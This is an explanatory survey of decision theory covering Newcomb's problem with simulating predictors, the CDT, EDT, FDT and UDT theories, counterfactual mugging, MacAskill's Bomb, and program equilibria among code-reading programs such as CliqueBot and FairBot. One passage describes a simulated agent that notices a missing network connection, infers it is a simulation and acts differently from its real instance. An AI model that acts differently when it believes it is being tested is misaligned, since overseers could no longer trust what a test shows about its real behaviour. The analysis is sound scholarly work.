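As with Armstrong's copies, the answer depends on what the agent cares about. If Dr Evil cares only about destroying the Earth, carrying on is worth 100 if he is on the Moon and nothing if he is the duplicate, since the replica's weapons don't work. He should therefore carry on, even though he thinks he may be the duplicate. A program that cares only about results in the outside world could likewise ignore a threat to its copies. A UDT agent in Dr Evil's position would also consider whether his enemies duplicate only people who would give in. If they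 do, a policy of never surrendering might have prevented the threat.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson rejects the equal split. He argues that principles requiring it usually confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they aren't. They can also lead to contradictions, since nobody can divide a total probability of 1 equally among infinitely many duplicates. But a selfish Dr Evil doesn't need an exact probability. With the payoffs above, he should surrender if the chance that he is the duplicate is above 1/11, or about 9%. He has a reason to hold out only if his evidence allows him to be more than about 91% sure that he is the original, and it is hard to see how it could, since the duplicate has exactly the same evidence.

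## Does a predictor that simulates the agent change what is rational?

Elga's Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, and Newcomb's predictor may put an agent in the same position. Suppose the predictor predicts the agent's choice by running a second instance of it. That instance also sees two boxes and has to choose. The agent might be that instance, in which case its choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the opaque box, so even a CDT agent has a reason to take only the opaque box.

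The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in a 2005 blog post and again in a 2013 book, and Neal made it in 2006. Neal finds it strange that other writers, including Lewis, described predictors that build a replica of the agent but did not notice that the agent might be the replica.

### Neal's calculation

Neal (2026) assumes that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that it wants the real agent to get the money either way. The table shows what the real agent receives.

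| | Agent is real, simulation took one | Agent is real, simulation took both | Agent is simulated, real one takes one | Agent is simulated, real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If the agent is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box gains the real agent $1 million. Neither act is better in both cases, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes no longer applies. A CDT agent that gives each case a probability of ½ calculates that taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, whatever the value of R.

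An EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence of what the other instance chooses:

- one box: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500
- both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

Under EDT, taking one box is better by $999,000 × R. At R = 0.99, taking one box is worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $5,995. The advantage is about twice as large as under CDT because a CDT agent counts only the effects of one choice, while an EDT agent also counts the matching choice that the other instance will probably make.

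The CDT figure holds at any R only because Neal assumes that errors occur when the real and simulated agents choose differently, and that the predictor always fills the box according to the simulation's choice. Neal also mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. Suppose the real and simulated agents always agree, and the assistant follows the simulation's choice with probability R and otherwise does the opposite. The simulated choice then changes the probability of the million by 2R − 1. A CDT agent takes one box if (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, so R must be above 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT's in the standard problem.

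Neal argues that if only a simulation could make a predictor almost never wrong, CDT joins EDT in recommending one box when the predictor is that accurate. Many people feel that one-boxing must be right in those cases and count this in EDT's favour, but if Neal is right, the feeling isn't evidence for either theory over the other.

### What if the simulated agent doesn't care, or knows what it is?

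A simulated agent might not care about the real agent's money. It would then have nothing at stake, since the predictor will presumably shut it down soon after it chooses. An agent with this attitude should choose as though it were real, so a CDT agent again takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated agent has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and can't rule out being real.

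Whether a simulated program has reason to help the real one depends on its goal. If the goal is to increase its owner's bank balance, both instances share it. If the goal is to increase a number stored in its own memory, the simulation gains nothing by helping. But for a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, a little concern is enough to make it take one box. When simulated, it only has to value each of the real agent's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent.

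An agent that cares fully about the real agent's payoff should take one box if the probability that it is simulated is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the odds don't have to be even.

The argument fails if the agent can tell which instance it is. Suppose the simulation notices a missing network connection and works out that it is simulated. It then takes one box, while the real agent takes both and collects $1,001,000. As Neal points out, the predictor won't be accurate about agents like this. A predictor's good record with similar agents is therefore some evidence that they couldn't tell whether they were simulated.

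Neal also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects this can reason that they are conscious and therefore real, and Neal thinks they should then take both boxes. A program gains nothing by reasoning this way. A simulation that runs the same code on the same input will also conclude that it is real and take both boxes, so the predictor will leave the box empty.

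Neal limits his conclusion to human beings. He accepts that a predictor could copy a program exactly and run it on a faster computer, but he doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the right choice for a person. One reason is that two computers running the same program in identical surroundings might contain two conscious beings or only one. The number may not matter to the choice between one box and two, because Neal's calculation applies if there are two beings, and if there is only one, its single choice causes both the prediction and the act, so taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000.

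### Several simulations and a small chance of taking both

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run three of them and go by the majority. Neal considers agents that choose at random, where every instance takes one box with the same probability p but draws its own random number. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the real agent's expected payoff is

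$$1{,}000{,}000\,(3p^2-2p^3)+1{,}000\,(1-p)$$

This is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it equals $1,000,000.08. Taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times therefore yields eight cents more on average than never doing so. The real agent sometimes gets the extra $1,000, while a single simulation that takes both boxes does not change the majority. If the sure prize were $100,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain would be about $843.

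Neal uses this case to argue against the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who can make only one choice. If they had to act alike, randomising would not help. It also does not help a program whose instances all start from the same random seed.

An agent in the middle of this problem has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. If it is simulated, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

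$$\tfrac34\times 2p(1-p)\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac14\times 1{,}000$$

This advantage is zero at the same p ≈ 0.99983, so a CDT agent that expects to follow the best policy has no reason to deviate from it. But the advantage is −$250 at p = 0. An agent that expects every other instance to take both boxes can't change the majority alone, so it takes both boxes, and the real agent gets $1,000. Always taking both boxes is therefore also stable for a CDT agent. Neal concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version of Newcomb's problem, but here the agent also needs a reason to settle on the better of two stable policies.

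### When can a CDT agent justify the best policy?

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this approach extends. They look for self-locating beliefs that would make a CDT agent content with the ex ante optimal policy in any problem where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy.

One example is a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. The agent can model it as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. This puts the agent in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, since there is one instance of the agent after heads and two after tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being simulated and a halfer gives 1/4. With the usual prizes, either probability is more than high enough for a CDT agent to take one box.

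The difference can matter when the sure prize is larger. Suppose it is $100,000 and the predictor is right 57% of the time, because it simulates the agent with probability 0.14 and otherwise decides at random whether to fill the box. Taking one box is the better policy, with an expected payoff of $570,000 against $530,000 for taking both. A thirder who uses CDT puts the probability of being simulated at 0.14/1.14, or about 12%, and takes one box. A halfer who uses CDT puts it at 7%, expects to lose $23,000 by taking one box, and so takes both.

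Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that the best policy is stable for a thirder who uses CDT when everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor stated a similar result in the title of a 2016 post, "In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy". SIA is the self-indication assumption, the thirder's rule. In a Cartesian environment, the world affects the agent only through its observations, and the agent affects the world only through its acts. A memoryless agent chooses using only its present observation, so a predictor in such a problem must run the agent.

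Taylor's result holds even if the agent is very unlikely to be simulated. Suppose a predictor runs a program once and uses the answer for 1,000 real instances, all of which pay into one account. Each instance assigns a probability of only 1/1,001 to being the simulation, but the simulation's choice is worth $1 billion. A CDT agent therefore expects about $998,000 more from taking one box than from taking both.

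Cooper and colleagues consider more than exact copies of the agent. They model each part of the world that depends on the agent as a function from the agent's policy to the probabilities of that part's actions. The results they can prove depend on this function.

| Property of the function | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and the best policy is stable under CDT |
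| Continuous | Simulation models can come as close to it as desired, and some of their stable policies approach the best policy |
| Differentiable | Suitable beliefs exist at each policy, and the best policy is stable under CDT |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy stable |

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and another player cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p). The other player always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin, and never does if the agent always defects. The other player can't achieve this by simulating the agent a fixed number of times, because simulations of the coin-tossing agent will sometimes all defect, and the other player would then have to defect, as it does against an agent that always defects. But the function is differentiable, so the third row of the table applies.

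A simple rule can produce a discontinuous function. In Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomizes at all, so even a tiny chance of taking both boxes means the box won't contain the million. The positive proofs don't cover rules like this.

The proofs also require that the decision problem end with probability 1 and that each instance make its random choices independently of the others. Cooper and colleagues show that the second condition can't be dropped. In the impossibility result, they count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its act affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in a situation that can't occur. They call a policy "best" if it has the highest expected payoff conditional on the agent's having it, which is EDT's standard.

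These results show that a CDT agent may keep to the best policy, but not that it will find it. A policy is stable if the slope of the expected payoff is zero or negative in the direction of every act. Even the worst policy can meet this condition, because the slope may be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with no memory of the first time and counts as cooperating only if she chooses to cooperate both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea at each decision and following the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives probability 6/7 to being simulated.

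| Dorothea cooperates | Average payoff | Stable under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 | Yes |
| 36% of the time | 1.68 | Yes |
| 88% of the time | 2.19 | Yes |
| Always | 2.08 | No |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy and 36% is the worst, yet she could settle on either.

The beliefs are also hard to accept as ordinary beliefs. If the predictor runs an extra simulation and ignores the result, the probability of being simulated changes, but the stable policies stay the same. Cooper and colleagues also want the method to work for twins who wear shoes of different colours. Each twin must then give some probability to being the other, even though she can see her own shoes.

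### Predictors that never run the agent

Predicting a program doesn't require running it. Suppose a program performs a billion steps of calculation and then takes both boxes whatever the result. A predictor can learn this from the last line without running the calculation. No simulated copy faces the boxes, so a CDT agent that knows how the predictor works can be sure it isn't a simulation, and it takes both boxes.

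Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act as the agent does should count as a copy of it. This gives the right policy but a badly calibrated belief. If predictors analysed 1,000 programs without running them, and each program assigned probability 1/2 to being simulated, none would in fact be simulated.

FDT doesn't need this belief. An FDT agent takes one box because the predictor's analysis depends on the agent's decision function, whether or not anyone runs that function. Neal argues that FDT is superfluous when the predictor simulates the agent, and leaves open whether a predictor could be accurate enough for FDT to matter without creating a second chooser. Such a predictor may not be possible for people, but for programs, one that analyzes the code without running it is a clear example.

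Analysing code causes a different problem when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed a case called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has too little time to run the agent, so it looks for a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent has plenty of time and knows the predictor's code, so it can work out the prediction before it chooses.

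Suppose that before choosing, the agent runs a long calculation to find out whether the box is full. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1 million if the box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both in either case. The predictor can follow this short argument without repeating the agent's calculation, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler program that always takes one box gets $1 million.

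Neal's argument doesn't apply here, because the agent knows the predictor was too weak to have run it. UDT agents that rely on proofs can fail in the same way. Given enough time, such an agent can prove what the prediction is, and then prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

The obvious fix is for the agent to decide how it will respond to the prediction before calculating what the prediction is. UDT already requires agents to choose their responses to observations in a similar way. But the prediction in Drescher's case is a mathematical result that the agent could have derived from the start. UDT therefore also needs a rule for how much an agent should calculate before it picks a policy, and a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent hasn't yet worked out.

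### Is prediction by simulation a form of copying?

When a predictor runs the agent's code on the same input, the simulation is a full copy of the agent and can be as uncertain as any other copy about which one it is. A predictor that only analyses the code makes no copy, so inspecting an agent's code raises problems that don't arise from copying it.

A CDT agent may take one box when a copy makes the prediction, yet it defects against a copy in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference comes from what the instances want and what they know. In Neal's case, both instances want the real agent to have the money, and neither knows which one it is. To match this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an operator runs a program on machines A and B, both instances care only about A's score, and neither knows which machine it is on. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers A's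 score by 1 or 2 points if the instance is on A, and raises it by 3 or 4 points if the instance is on B. At even odds, cooperating raises A's expected score by 0.5 points if the other instance cooperates and by 1.5 if it defects, so a CDT agent cooperates. If each instance wants points only for itself, a CDT agent defects even if it doesn't know which machine it is on.

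## Should an agent whose code has been read keep to its policy after seeing the outcome?

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did. In other cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent finds out first. The hitchhiker decides whether to pay only after she reaches the city, when the driver has already acted on the prediction.

### Choosing when the prediction is already known

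CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay in the city, where they are already safe. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver nearly always notices. If the agent is a program and the driver can read its code, she can check what it will do on arrival.

An FDT agent pays, because it treats the driver's prediction as depending on the same function that it runs in the city.

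Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent does see both boxes full. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1 million, so CDT and EDT agents take both. An FDT agent asks what follows from each output its function could return on seeing two full boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, the sums are:

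- take one box when both are full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes when both are full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. It imagines that if it took both boxes, the large box would probably have been empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In both, the agent receives something worth $1 million if it will predictably give up $1,000 afterwards, and the better policy is ahead by $979,010. Yet many philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Their intuitions change with the story, which makes them poor evidence for either side. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people picture the money left behind when they think about the boxes and death in the desert when they think about the hitchhiker, or that cheating a rescuer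 seems immoral.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules and knows that the coin has landed tails. CDT and EDT agents keep the $100, because paying now gets them nothing back. FDT and UDT agents pay, because before the toss, with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying was worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.505.

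EDT agents can also depart from the best policy in cases where CDT agents follow it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her asking for $1,000, but sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be certain evidence that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites. If one house in a hundred has them, a policy of paying costs $990 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

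| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT | Average advantage of the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | $979,010 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take one | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |
| Termite letter, on receiving it | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | $990 |

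### How an updateless agent decides

Wei Dai set out the idea behind UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on LessWrong. He asks readers to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code, S. The AI receives an input string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output, Y. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs S as a subroutine, so by choosing Y, the AI determines what S returns wherever the world runs it on X.

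The AI may be unsure which program describes its world, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, a probability for each, and a utility for each way they could run. It then decides as follows:

1. It looks through the candidate worlds for every place that runs S on X, or that depends logically on the result, such as a predictor's model of S.
2. For each possible output, it estimates how each world would run. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition" module and admits that nobody knows how to build one.
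3. It weights the resulting utilities by the probabilities it started with and returns the output with the highest total.

In symbols, the AI returns

$$Y^*=\underset{Y}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_i p_i\sum_e P_Y(e\mid i)\,U_i(e)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the starting probability of world *i*, *P_Y(e | i)* is the estimated probability that world *i* runs in way *e* if S returns Y on X, and *Uᵢ(e)* is the utility of world *i* running in that way.

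An ordinary agent that sees tails reduces the probability of heads to zero, so it ignores the $10,000. A UDT agent leaves both probabilities at ½. The input "tails" still determines which output the agent is choosing, namely the one that S returns on "tails". In the tails world, returning "pay" costs $100. In the heads world, the predictor works out what S would return on "tails", so returning "pay" brings in $10,000.

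An agent that keeps to its policy can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an AI that predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and scores higher the more probability it gave to the right colour. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Its predictions therefore match those of an agent that updates on each draw. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what happens in one possible world depends on what the agent would do in another.

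This also answers an objection William MacAskill makes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and found the opposite. MacAskill argues that judging by the earlier probabilities would lead this person to still order avocado. But the AI researcher Abram Demski replied that, by those same probabilities, the best policy is to order whichever turns out to taste better.

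Dai's original AI chooses an output only for the input it has received. That can fail when several instances have to coordinate. Suppose two instances, labelled 1 and 2, win only if they press different buttons. To evaluate either button, an instance needs to know what the program does with the other label. In a 2010 revision, the AI chooses a complete rule, such as "left if 1, right if 2", and then applies it to its own input.

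A policy can be "best in advance" only according to someone's probabilities at a particular time. A comment under Dai's post suggests that the AI should do what its creator would have wanted. Given unlimited time, the creator could have written a table with the best output for every input. When writing it, the creator would have expected to gain $4,950 by entering "pay" for tails. But if the creator had already seen the coin land tails, the best entry would have been "refuse". An AI whose starting probabilities reflect no knowledge of the toss would pay even if the coin had landed years before anyone wrote its code. Demski says that a UDT agent gets the highest expected utility by its own prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with. That makes the standard precise, but someone still has to choose the prior, and whether the agent pays can depend on that choice.

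### Binding, rewriting and choosing without preparation

While still in the desert, the hitchhiker could arrange to forfeit $2,000 if she doesn't pay the driver, so that paying becomes her best act in the city. A program in her position could instead rewrite its own code so that it will pay. A UDT agent pays without any such arrangement, because the best policy requires it.

A CDT agent would use either of the first two methods if the driver had not yet decided, because committing would cause her rescue. She would pay almost $979,010 for the chance to commit. But suppose a predictor copies a program's code and fills the boxes on Monday, the program learns of this on Tuesday, and it will choose on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a CDT program has reason to rewrite itself for predictors who copy its code from then on, but it would keep its old rule for Monday's predictor and take both boxes.

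Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think the correct theory should endorse its own use. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to follow a different rule tomorrow. They also have a reasonable answer to the argument from commitment. The agent had reason to commit because doing so would change the prediction, and that reason disappears once the predictor has acted.

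In counterfactual mugging, an agent may first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, when it is too late to prepare. It could have adopted a general rule of paying in all such cases, but only if it had thought of them in time. A UDT agent doesn't need the foresight that preparation takes or the money it sometimes costs.

An EDT agent would pay to avoid information. If somebody covered the large box before the agent looked, it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and expect $990,000. With the box uncovered, it expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the cover. A UDT agent would pay nothing for the cover, because seeing the million doesn't change its choice.

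### MacAskill's bomb

Paying $100 after tails is a small sacrifice. MacAskill describes a case called Bomb in which the sacrifice is much larger. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box, which contains a bomb, means burning slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb on the left only if the simulation took the right-hand box. She erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

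CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, but according to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the bomb. Suppose the FDT agent values its life at $1 trillion. If its function returns "left" on seeing the bomb, only a mistake by the predictor can put a bomb there, so the expected loss is a trillionth of a dollar. If its function returns "right", it will almost certainly have to pay $100. MacAskill thinks taking the bomb violates one of the most basic requirements on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this requirement, an agent that is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome.

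A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the right policy depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken that box for free. An agent can then follow the rule "left if the box is empty, right if it holds a bomb", which costs $100 only when the predictor makes a mistake. In this version, a UDT agent that sees the bomb pays the $100. It would take the left-hand box only if the predictor had also shown the simulation a bomb.

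But then the agent that sees the bomb may be the simulation, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. Suppose it doesn't know which it is and cares about the real agent. If it expects to take the left box, almost every instance that sees a bomb is a simulation, and a simulation that takes the left box saves the real agent $100. If it expects to take the right box, both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, so it has a one-half chance of being real, which makes the left box far too dangerous. Both policies are therefore stable for a CDT agent that counts instances as thirders do.

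An agent that cares only about itself has no reason to choose the left-hand box. If it is the simulation, it will stop running whatever it picks, and if it is real, choosing that box will kill it. The commenter adds that UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which individual is "me". This is a limitation for people, who may well be selfish in this way, but a designer can avoid it by giving an AI other goals.

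MacAskill's objection is strongest if the agent knows that it is real. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and complains after losing. He also insists that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it. As Bomb is described, agents who would take the left-hand box hardly ever find a bomb there. But the gambler can't withdraw his bet, whereas the agent can still pay $100 and live, which weakens the comparison. Demski could answer that an agent who would withdraw on seeing the bomb never had those odds. MacAskill, however, does not see why an agent's success in other worlds should count in favour of what it does in this one.

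### Do FDT agents end up better off?

Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts very reliably would probably not have blackmailed someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. He admits he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept, but he disputes the claim that FDT agents do better.

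An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why the answer depends on who is counted. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she expects the victim to pay. Suppose she recognises everyone who would pay, but has a 0.09% chance of mistaking a person who would refuse for one who would pay. Among 10,000 people of each kind, the average results are:

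| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| People she blackmails | 10,000 | 9 |
| Average loss among those she blackmails | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among all 10,000 | $1,000 | $900 |

An FDT agent refuses because of the last row. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. Schwarz prefers to compare agents facing the same decision, however they came to face it, and agents that pay do far better by that test. He accepts that an engineer might care about results over an agent's whole lifetime. But the engineer could then build a CDT agent too proud to give in, and blackmailers would leave it alone as well.

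Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. FDT can do worse in other problems, such as one where a mind reader rewards people for following EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

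Schwarz's case of the man deciding whether to have children is harder to dismiss, because nobody in it sets out to punish FDT agents. A commenter on his post argued that the case is impossible if every son must choose as his father did, since it would require an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he meant the father probably made the same choice, not that he certainly did, and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there. Defenders of FDT have called the case unfair. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post on Schwarz's side, accepts that gangs who beat up followers of FDT would not show the theory to be wrong. It holds that in a world rigged against rational people, being rational sometimes leaves people worse off. If that is right, average winnings can't settle the argument for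 either side.

### Judging the act or the policy

MacAskill distinguishes what makes a choice right from how a person should go about choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player will do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes a "global" version of CDT, which judges acts, rules and character traits each by its own effects. On this view, the hitchhiker should become the kind of person who pays, but once she is in the city, the right act is to refuse to pay. If she pays, she acts irrationally, even though the disposition that led her to pay was rational to have.

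Demski rejects this separation. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. He also argues that CDT and EDT agents would choose FDT over their own theories for many future problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill replies that FDT, understood as advice on which procedure to run, isn't really a rival to CDT, and that the best procedure would in any case be a messy collection of shortcuts.

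Both sides accept that paying is the better policy for the hitchhiker before the driver decides, and that refusing leaves her $1,000 richer afterwards. They disagree about whether "rational" describes the act on its own or the policy it belongs to, and further calculation won't settle that disagreement.

Two proposals for judging the policy avoid FDT's need to suppose something impossible. In one, Barnett compares policies by their causal effects and does not let the agent condition on certain observations. Barnett grants that this is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent must give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does. This approach needs an account of when a policy begins, because a policy can cause a prediction only if it already exists when the prediction is made.

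Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive expected utility in 2010. The agent uses its initial probabilities to find the overall strategy with the highest expected utility, then does what that strategy prescribes now. It therefore pays in counterfactual mugging if it initially gave heads an even chance. Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham's work among the forerunners of FDT. Middle positions like this one differ from FDT more in method than in advice. If the predictor in Bomb showed the bomb to a simulation running the agent's policy, an agent that judges policies without regard to the note will also take the left-hand box.

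A 2026 forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, proposes leaving the theory of rational acts unchanged and explaining the updateless choice as something like cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same but, according to the post, are much less counterintuitive when put this way. The explanation is most natural for the hitchhiker, who promised to pay. The agent in Bomb made no promise, so it would have to honour a commitment that its past self never made but would have wanted to make.

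## How can programs cooperate by reading or simulating each other?

Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even if they aren't copies, because each can base its choice on what it finds in the other. In the usual prediction problem, by contrast, the predictor reads the agent's code but the agent can't see how the predictor works. Game theorists study mutual code-reading with program games, in which the players are the people who write the programs. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an act.

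Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither author could do better by replacing only their own program. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0 points.

### Cooperating only with an exact match

In the 1980s, the economist Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both authors submit CliqueBot, they get 3 points each. If one switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and that author gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

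Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in a 1998 book, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved a general result about it, known as a folk theorem. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by choosing their acts independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1.

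The proof uses programs like CliqueBot. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise holds the other player to the minimax payoff. The chosen outcome can be unfair. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The player who gets 1.5 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

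Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows any program and instead reduces a player's payoff as computing time increases.

CliqueBot's weakness is that any difference between the texts makes both programs defect, even an added comment that doesn't change how either one runs. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives Filan (2026) the example of a stray space. He also imagines one author writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". Authors who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is much harder if they write long programs independently or years apart. An author could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to work out in advance which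 programs belong on it.

Researchers therefore look for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. They generally call such programs "robust", but Oesterheld says that the literature has no formal definition of robustness. One difficulty is deciding how much defection a program should tolerate. If the other program cooperates 95% of the time, it isn't obvious how severely to punish it for defecting the other 5%.

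### Looking for a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

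When FairBot plays another FairBot, each seems to need a proof about what the other can prove, which would depend on what the first can prove, and so on without end. It looks equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Löb's theorem, which can mislead a program in the five-and-ten problem, here settles the matter in favour of cooperation. Call the programs 1 and 2. The argument has four steps:

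1. From the code of program 1, one can prove that if there is a proof that program 2 cooperates, then program 1 cooperates. The same holds with the programs swapped.
2. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "both programs cooperate". It would contain a proof about each program, so by step 1 both would cooperate. The statement would therefore be true if it were provable, and Peano arithmetic can prove this.
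3. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
4. Each program finds such a proof and cooperates.

The proof is finite, and neither program has to run the other. The programs' texts don't have to match either, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do many FairBots that use different axioms. An author who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets at most 1, because there will be no proof that the new program cooperates.

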